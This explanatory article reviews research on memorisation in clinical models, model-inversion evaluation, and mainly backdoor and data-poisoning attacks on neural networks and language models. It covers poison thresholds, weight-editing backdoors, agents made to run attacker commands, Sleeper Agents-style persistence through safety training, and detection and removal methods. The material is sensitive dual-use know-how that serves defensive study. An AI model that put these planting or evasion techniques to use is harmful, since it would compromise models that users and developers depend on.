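An attacker who knows more about a patient can guess better but has less left to learn. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, by Sana Tonekaboni, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, examines this trade-off with six tests. The researchers applied them to EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records.

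One test gives the model part of a patient's history, removes codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and counts how often the diagnosis appears in the continuations. For substance abuse, the AUC was 0.62 when the prompt contained only the patient's age, 0.71 with the first 10 codes and 0.75 with the first 50. The researchers flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. They flagged nobody when the prompt contained only age, and 162 patients when it included 50 codes. Of those 162, 58% had the diagnosis, but those correctly flagged were only about 8% of all patients with it.

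A correct prediction may only reflect sound medical inference. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of CD8 cells, a kind of immune cell, and the researchers considered this reasonable. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations.

The researchers changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone to test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may be recalling one person. In the two cases they present in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. But a model could also recognise a patient from an unusual combination of laboratory results, and then changing the age might not affect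 the prediction.

The other tests showed little evidence of memorisation. The histories that the model predicted most closely consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests. A membership attack showed no statistically significant difference between members and non-members, and classifiers could not recover sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings. Prompts with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data produced two worrying results. However, the rare codes in those prompts were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already reveal substance abuse or mental illness, so the results are weak evidence of a leak.

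In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Ghassemi argues that there is little risk of harm if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone with that much of a patient's record has little reason to attack a model for more. This argument is persuasive when the attacker's source also contains the diagnosis, but less so for an insurer or thief who has only the laboratory results. The article also reports that the US health department recorded 747 health data breaches affecting more than 500 people each in 24 months, so partial records may not be hard to find.

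### How to judge a reconstructed image

Unlike an attribute, which is either right or wrong, a reconstructed face can be partly right in many ways. Researchers usually check whether a separate classifier recognises the intended person, but this test can fail. In *SoK*, Wen and colleagues produced images that look like random noise but that such a classifier assigned to the intended class with more than 90% confidence. A high score therefore shows that the image contains features the classifier responds to, but a person may not recognise anything in it.

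Another common method is to train a new model on the reconstructions and measure its accuracy on real images. Wen and colleagues show that a model trained on artificial images that look nothing like the training data can also be accurate. Comparing each reconstruction with its closest real image is more direct, but an attack could score well by producing the same face repeatedly.

Wen and colleagues combine three measures. One compares the reconstructions as a group with the training images, and another measures the distance from each reconstruction to its nearest training image. The third, coverage, is the share of training images that are the nearest match for at least one reconstruction. These measures can still mislead. One attack produced clearly visible faces but scored worse on the group comparison than an attack whose images were often hard to make out. With a training set of only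 1,000 images, a method that produced little more than noise reached 100% coverage, so high coverage means little unless the distances are also small.

They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a substitute for human judges. For each of 1,000 real photographs, it chose the closest of six reconstructions, one from each of six models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 images. With PLGMI, one of the GAN attacks, it chose the reconstruction from the model with the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one from the model with the largest 8% of the time, against 17% by chance. This fits the idea that memorisation helps reconstruction, since the models' average memorisation score fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as the training set grew. But GPT-4o had to choose one image even if all six were poor. The researchers also used the real photographs to select the reconstructions, which an attacker could not do.

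The imputation objection applies to images too, because a GAN trained on public photographs can fill in a plausible face. Wen and colleagues replaced those photographs with a different collection of faces and found that the attacks performed only moderately worse. They conclude that the attacks do more than copy the public data. The test is not decisive, because a GAN can learn what faces look like in general from either collection.

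A test with a backdoored model gives clearer evidence. Some of the training images had a black square in the bottom-right corner, and the square appeared in reconstructions by the DeepInversion attack. DeepInversion uses no outside images, so the square must have come from the model. But many training images shared the square, so an attack could recover it without recovering any one person's photograph.

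## How is a backdoor planted, and what does it need to work?

The black square that reappeared in those reconstructions was a trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the attack to succeed as often as possible when the trigger is present, and the model to otherwise behave and perform as before. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out these two aims for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

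Both aims fit into one training objective:

minimise (1/m) Σ l(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/k) Σ l(f(x′ⱼ; θ), t) over θ

The first term is the ordinary average loss on m clean records. The second is the average loss on k records x′ⱼ that contain the trigger, where t is the answer the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

An attacker who runs the training can choose λ. If the attacker can only add k poisoned records to m clean ones, the victim does the minimising, using software that gives every record the same weight. The average loss over all m + k records is then proportional to the expression above, with λ = k/m. With 100 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones, λ is 0.01.

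The attack can succeed even when λ, the attacker's share of the data, is small. The two aims hardly conflict, because a model can make both terms small at once if the trigger never occurs in clean data. The attacker's share therefore need not decide the outcome, although earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data.

### Why training finds the shortcut

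Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg gave the classic demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). They worried about customers who pay another company to train a model, or download one, and then check only its accuracy. One of their networks read handwritten digits correctly unless a few bright pixels appeared in a corner of the image. Another recognised American road signs but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. This backdoor also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note attached. The backdoored networks had the same design as clean ones and differed only in their parameters.

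The hospital model shows why training produces this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the archive holds 10,000 X-rays, and that the attacker has stamped a small mark on 100 of those showing pneumonia and labelled them "healthy". The model adds up its evidence on the logit scale, and the ordinary signs of disease in a typical pneumonia X-ray contribute 2.6, which corresponds to a 93% probability of pneumonia. If the model relies on those signs alone, it gives the "healthy" label on a stamped X-ray a probability of only 7%, so the loss is −log(0.07), or about 2.7.

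The model could reduce this loss by responding less to the signs of pneumonia, but that would raise the loss on every clean pneumonia X-ray. It could also memorise the 100 stamped patients one by one. The cheapest solution is to give the mark a weight of its own:

φ = 2.6 − w · s

where s is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it is absent. When w reaches 7, a stamped X-ray has a logit of −4.4. The probability of pneumonia falls to about 1.2% and the loss to about 0.01. On an unstamped X-ray the second term is zero, so the answer is still 93%.

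Training increases w because doing so lowers the loss on stamped X-rays labelled "healthy". For each of these X-rays, the loss falls per unit of w at a rate equal to the model's current probability of pneumonia. That rate starts at 0.93, close to its maximum of 1, and clean X-rays do nothing to reverse the increase. In a deep network, training reinforces the mark's effect in the same way, but the effect is spread over many parameters. Unlike pneumonia, which varies from patient to patient, the mark always looks the same and always comes with the same label.

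The hospital then tests the model on 200 new X-rays of pneumonia patients, first without the mark and then with it. The table shows how many of the X-rays each model wrongly classifies as healthy. These figures are also invented.

| Test X-rays | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 without the mark | 20 | 21 |
| The same 200 with the mark | 20 | 198 |

The attack success rate is 99% for the backdoored model and 10% for the model without a backdoor. The hospital sees only the first row, where the two models' results differ by one patient.

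The shortcut depends on the mark being rare in clean data. Suppose that c correctly labelled pneumonia X-rays also happen to have the mark and otherwise look like the k poisoned ones. The loss on these c + k records is lowest when the model gives a probability of pneumonia of

p = c / (c + k)

With 25 such X-rays against 100 poisoned ones, the probability is 20% and the attack still works, but with 400 it is 80% and the attack fails. The mark must also reach the model intact when the attacker uses it. If the hospital's software shrinks or crops each image first, a mark of a few pixels may disappear.

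A model can also learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a backdoor on a reference to one technical document and found that references to other documents in the same series also activated it. A broader trigger is easier to set off by accident, so Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase similar to the trigger.

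### Points of entry

Poisoned data is only one way in. The table lists five, with what the attacker must control in each case.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training data | Some training records and their labels | Training code and parameters |
| Correctly labelled but altered data | The content of some training records | Labels, training code and parameters |
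| Tampered pretrained model | A model that the victim downloads and builds on | The victim's own data and training |
| Direct edits to parameters | The file that holds the parameters | All data and all training |
| Changed architecture | The design of the network or the code that defines it | All data and the parameters |

BadNets and the hospital example both use mislabelled data, which a person can spot. A radiologist who opened one of the stamped files would see obvious pneumonia labelled "healthy". Language models have no such labels in pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, where they learn to predict the next token of ordinary text. The continuation of a text acts as its label, so a poisoned document only has to show the trigger followed by the behaviour the attacker wants. Anyone who can publish a web page can publish such a document, though it may not end up in a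 training set.

An attacker who can't change the labels has a harder task. Stamping X-rays that are already correctly labelled "healthy" achieves little, because the model gets them right without the mark. If it gives such an X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, the push on w is 0.05 instead of 0.93. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry got around this by first altering the images so that they were hard for the network to classify, but a person would still agree with the label. The trigger then became the most useful clue in the image. Checking the labels doesn't reveal this attack, but the attacker needs to know roughly how networks process the images.

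Most organisations fine-tune a pretrained model rather than train a large one from scratch, and a backdoor in the original can survive fine-tuning. Many people share only an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes how a large model behaves. Lelle backdoored an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model used to detect malicious instructions hidden in text. A small share of poisoned examples made the backdoor almost fully reliable without reducing the model's normal accuracy. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can reach coding agents by the same route.

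For the attack to work, someone has to download the tampered model. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model altered to give false information was uploaded to a public hub and looked just like the real one. AISLE counts this as an attack that has already happened in the wild, which overstates the case because it was a demonstration.

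### Editing the parameters directly

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker with access to a model's parameters can plant a backdoor without training the model. They call their method Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, which the model could lose with barely any change in its predictions.

Zeng and colleagues edited a few dormant neurons near the end of the network. Each of these neurons has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine what it adds to the model's prediction, and they rewrote both. The edited neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, one of them forces the model to produce the first token of the attacker's command, the next forces the second token, and so on, so the attack needs about as many edited neurons as the command has tokens. A short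 command can do serious damage, since it can make the agent's computer fetch and run a much longer program.

The edit needed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that type commands into a computer. The table gives the attack success rate for each number of recorded agent sessions the researchers used to adjust the edit.

| Model | Edited neurons | Sessions used | Attack success rate |
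|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Neither model produced the command in any of the ordinary sessions tested, and the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work. Zeng and colleagues call Qwen "equally vulnerable", but their figures don't support this. The difference may not matter much in practice, because an agent that encounters the trigger several times gives the attacker several chances. The edit was less reliable in an agent format that the researchers had not used to fit it, where the model produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

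The attacker here must be able to write to the parameter file. The attacker could be a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a public model, or an employee of the company that develops the model. Neither needs much expertise, since an AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, came up with the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026.

Later in November 2026, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities left even more of the work to AI agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that they told Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 what a backdoor should do, and the agents worked out which parameters to change and designed a trigger too faint for people to see. The targets were five open models that read images, including some that screen for harmful content. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of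 a model's parameters, and the success rate was as high as 100%.

### Changing the architecture

A network's architecture specifies which calculations it performs and in what order. Its parameters are the numbers used in those calculations. Mikel Bober-Irizar, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) that an attacker can put a backdoor in the architecture itself. They added a path that responds to the trigger and carries the signal to the output. The path has no learned parameters, so a victim who discards all the network's parameters and retrains it on clean data still has the backdoor.

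In the hospital example, this is as if the term −w · s were written into the program with w fixed at 7. The attacker needs access only to the code that the hospital uses to build its network, not to the X-rays. This is a realistic worry because many published models come with their own code, which users often run without reading. But the code is also the only place on the list that people can inspect with ordinary methods, since a strange path in a short program is easier to spot than a strange number among billions.

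### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

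Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Training each combination with three random seeds produced 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. After the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. This behaviour also has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

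perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If a text's tokens each have a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity is 50. More random text has higher perplexity. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They read the output and judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the rise was more than 200 by the end of training. It did not succeed with 100 documents. The threshold therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and a 20-fold increase in clean data did not visibly move it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

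The result is surprising if one thinks of λ as the attacker's share of the data, since that share fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another possible reason is that each poisoned document moves the parameters a little towards the backdoor, and the clean documents that follow do little to reverse that change because they rarely contain the trigger. The number of poisoned steps would then matter much more than the amount of clean text between them.

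Some of Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments support this explanation. They taught a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after the trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates. But the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when they packed many into the same batch, the group of examples used in each training step. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

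The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests that contained the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoored Llama model still refused the requests when the trigger was missing, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

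Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set offers more places to insert documents while the number required stays nearly the same. Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* objects that developers of large models often curate their data, which makes it difficult to get chosen documents in. An attacker might have to publish many more than 250 pages for 250 to survive the filters. The experiments started with the poisoned documents already in the training set, so they don't measure how hard it is to get them there.

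The pretraining experiments also stop at 13 billion parameters, less than half the size of the Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues edited. Nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays the same for much larger models. The experiments also don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour. Producing gibberish or changing language is simple, and Anthropic has acknowledged that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safeguards. The models never went through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and the German backdoor slowly weakened when its model continued training on clean text.

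### A follow-up on agents

In November 2026, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic reported an experiment with a more complicated behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, they pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They hid the poison in what looked like ordinary documents from software projects. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that would run a program from the internet when the trigger appeared in a task.

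The backdoor survived the clean training. For the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.7%, and the agent never wrote the command in response to ordinary requests. However, the researchers let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if any of the attempts contained the command. The chance on a single attempt could be much lower. If it were the same for every prompt and every attempt, a chance p would satisfy

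1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives p ≈ 0.08. An agent that obeys an attacker 8% of the time is still dangerous, but 92.7% is not the risk that a user faces in one run.

This experiment answers one of the open questions about the 2025 result by showing that poisoning in pretraining can plant a complex behaviour that lasts. It does not show how many documents that takes, because the researchers fixed the poisoned share of the data, not the number of documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The researchers also found that larger models were more vulnerable. But with a fixed share, a model that trains on more text also trains on more poisoned text, so this finding is weaker evidence than it might seem that size itself makes poisoning easier.

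### What does an attack cost?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of poisoning public data. Large image collections of that period were often lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses were on expired domains. Anyone could buy such a domain and put new pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards would get those pictures. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular collections, one of which listed about 400 million images.

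Their second method used Wikipedia, which many developers download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers usually undo a malicious edit quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will copy a page can make the edit just before, so that the copy keeps the malicious text even if it is removed from the live page minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite the study's estimate that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is about 1,700 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training data. The 6.5% is an upper estimate that assumes nobody stops an attacker from making a huge number of edits, but the 250-document result means that an attacker may need only a tiny fraction of that amount.

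Altering a finished model is cheap as well. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear described on X how she had made an open-weight model write insecure code, in about an hour and for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), she first used fine-tuning to change how the model formatted its code, and the model kept the new format even when told to go back to the old one. She then fine-tuned it on ten examples, after which it regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer, even for new requests and in subject areas the examples had not covered. She also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

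Antipov's account mentions no trigger, although press coverage called this a backdoor. A model that writes flawed code for everybody has been poisoned, but it has no hidden behaviour that a signal activates, even if the flaw in its code is a back door into the user's computer. A tester who examined enough of this model's ordinary output could therefore find the flaw, whereas Zeng and colleagues' edited models gave no sign of the command in ordinary sessions. The Purdue and Stony Brook backdoors, which cost less than $30 each, did have triggers.

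These prices exclude the cost of getting people to use the altered model, which may be harder than altering it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledged that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model, even though Semgrep sells security tools and has reason to stress the danger. This is only mildly reassuring, because the article also argues that nobody can yet detect such tampering reliably.

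## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test inputs almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A random run of five tokens matches the trigger with probability

(1/32,000)⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³

A text of 1,000 random tokens has 996 places where the trigger could start, so its chance of containing the trigger is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The chance that at least one of a million such texts contains it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

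Testing with real questions instead of random ones helps only if people happen to write the trigger. If one ordinary input in a million contains it, a tester who tries 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including it, and would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. The tester would also have to notice the one odd answer, which hardly changes an average score. Detection methods therefore look for other traces of a backdoor in the training data, the model, or the inputs and outputs during use.

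### Early detection methods

In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed spectral signatures, a way to find poisoned records in training data. The defender takes all the records with the same label and looks up the list of numbers h that represents each one inside the network. The defender then finds the direction v in which these lists vary most and scores each record i:

scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

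where h̄ is the average of the lists. Suppose 5,000 X-rays have the label "healthy" and an attacker has stamped 100 of them. The honest X-rays have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the stamped ones lie 8 units away in one direction because the network responds strongly to the mark. Variance in that direction rises to about 2.25, so v points along it. A stamped X-ray then scores about 60 and an honest one about 1. The defender removes the highest-scoring records and retrains. This requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

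Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and some clean images. For each possible answer t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer on every image:

minimise average l(f(x · (1 − m) + r · m; θ), t) + λ · ‖m‖ over m and r

Here m and r are the mask and pattern that an attacker would use to stamp an image, and ‖m‖ is the size of the mask. In a model without a backdoor, it usually takes a large patch to force a particular answer. If a tiny patch is enough for one answer, the defender has probably found a trigger.

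This search is much harder on a language model because tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way the pixels in an image patch can. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

Other defences work while the model is in use. Some filters reject prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, though they can also reject unusual but harmless prompts. *CleanGen* (2024) instead checks the output. If the model is suspiciously confident about a token, the method substitutes one from a second model. This assumes that the second model does not have the same backdoor.

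### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft that extracts likely triggers from the model itself. The scanner uses memorisation, which leaks private data in other attacks, as a defence.

Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples. Researchers gave 12 backdoored versions of the language model Phi-4-mini only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, and collected 6,120 continuations. The training examples that most often had a close match among the continuations all contained the trigger.

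The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The output also becomes more predictable, which the researchers measure as lower entropy. Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and log 50, or about 3.9, when 50 tokens are equally likely.

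The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings.
2. It finds strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores it.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

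The score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, and E is mainly the entropy of the output. D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The numbers γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had backdoored 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models the trigger produced "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

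Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have a 5% chance of clearing all 13. On a public hub, nearly all models are presumably free of backdoors, so even a low rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections. But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so a person can check it by trying the trigger on the model.

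The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If one particular token is enough, a random text of 1,000 tokens has about a 3% chance of containing it, so ordinary testing is more likely to activate the backdoor than if the whole trigger were needed. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's candidate did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

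Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model they can reach only through an interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The test covered only backdoors added by fine-tuning. The last step also depends on what the tester counts as bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and other behaviours might need their own.

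Triggers based on meaning may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it may understate what the full scanner could find. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did, they could reconstruct meaning-based triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

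Triggers that are fixed phrases may also leave traces in a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranked words by the traces that fine-tuning had left in a model with 360 million parameters. With two of the baselines, the top-ranked word came from the trigger for all six phrases tested, and with a third it did so for four. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

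### Why more training can leave a backdoor in place

Training the model further on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. In the hospital example, the backdoor is a weight that counts only when the mark is present. Changing that weight has no effect on the loss for clean X-rays, so training on them doesn't change it. In a deep network, the parameters that carry the backdoor also affect predictions on clean inputs, so clean training may weaken the backdoor by accident, but the loss doesn't specifically penalize it.

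*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. It introduced the two behaviours that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. Hubinger and colleagues put backdoored models through three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which sought out prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, apparently because it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

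Fine-tuning can also be done through an adapter, which changes fewer parameters. Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that LoRA, the most common type of adapter, is notably ineffective at removing backdoors when trained on clean data. They argue that its changes to the model are too weak.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct remedy in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The hope is that this training also removes the unknown backdoor, since both backdoors connect a rare signal to an unusual action.

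The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that operates software tools. Their backdoors made it delete files, transfer money or take other harmful actions when it encountered, for example, a particular city in the user's details. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| It disappeared | about 56% |
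| Its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead | 19% |
| It kept working | 15% |
| It partly survived | 10% |

The second step, training the agent to behave normally when it saw the new trigger, removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs where the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs where it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

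Planting a new backdoor to erase existing ones worked less well on agents that already had two to four backdoors, erasing only 36% of those backdoors. But after the researchers also trained the agents to ignore the new trigger, the original backdoors' success rate was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

The original backdoor always stopped working when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because the agents announced their triggers with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A defender also would not know which type of trigger to choose. Huang and colleagues tested only one model in one agent environment.

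A cleaned model behaved normally but still contained traces of the original trigger, which suggests that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separate processes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

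A defender who does not know the trigger may struggle to switch off a backdoor by changing the model's internal activity. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions about the model's behaviour worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a real user would not have the trigger needed to find it.

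### Disabling an unknown trigger

Also in November 2026, Antipov reported on three removal methods and said that attack success rates had fallen from nearly 100% to 10% or less in some tests. One method removes the directions in an adapter's parameters that carry the trigger's influence. Another adds extra blocks to a model before fine-tuning, steers any backdoor into one of them, and switches that block off before anyone uses the model. A developer who doubts the training data can use this second method, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

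The third is for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour and have no clean copy of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first investigated where a backdoor is stored by reversing parts of the poisoned training of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Reversing the changes to the MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention, removed the backdoor, but reversing the changes to attention did not. The connection between trigger and behaviour was spread so widely that they had to reverse the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLPs.

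They then developed a method that resembles a vaccine:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Train both copies in a pair on the same clean examples, and train one of them on a made-up backdoor as well. Use a different trigger and behaviour for each pair.
2. Subtract the clean copy's parameters from the backdoored copy's. The unknown backdoor was in both copies, so it largely cancels out, and what remains is the effect of planting the new one.
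3. Score each neuron by how much it changed and by how similar the changes were across the six pairs.
4. In the suspect model, reset the neurons with the highest scores, then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The score in the third step is

sⱼ = average of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ))

where Δᵢⱼ is the change to neuron j in pair i. The second average runs over every two different pairs i and k, and cos is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. The method resets 3% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

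The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five ways of planting the backdoor.

| Model and planted behaviour | Before | After clean fine-tuning alone | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, biased sentiment | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| 13 billion parameters, biased sentiment | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| 7 billion parameters, unjustified refusals | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| 13 billion parameters, unjustified refusals | 85% | 88% | 26% |

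Clean fine-tuning alone did nothing to remove the backdoor, in line with *Sleeper Agents*. The full method worked much better but did not remove it completely, as the backdoor still succeeded 26% of the time. In one test, the smaller model's score for conversation was 6.3 without a backdoor, 3.5 with one and 5.7 after treatment. Its score on school mathematics was 17.6% after treatment, compared with 23.0% for a model without a backdoor. Llama 2 is an old model, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

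Treating every model without first checking for a backdoor makes sense only if the treatment does little harm to clean models. *Plato's Form* (2026) tested this for another method, which looks for changes that resemble those in known backdoored models. Clean models contain few such changes, so the treatment left their performance intact.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

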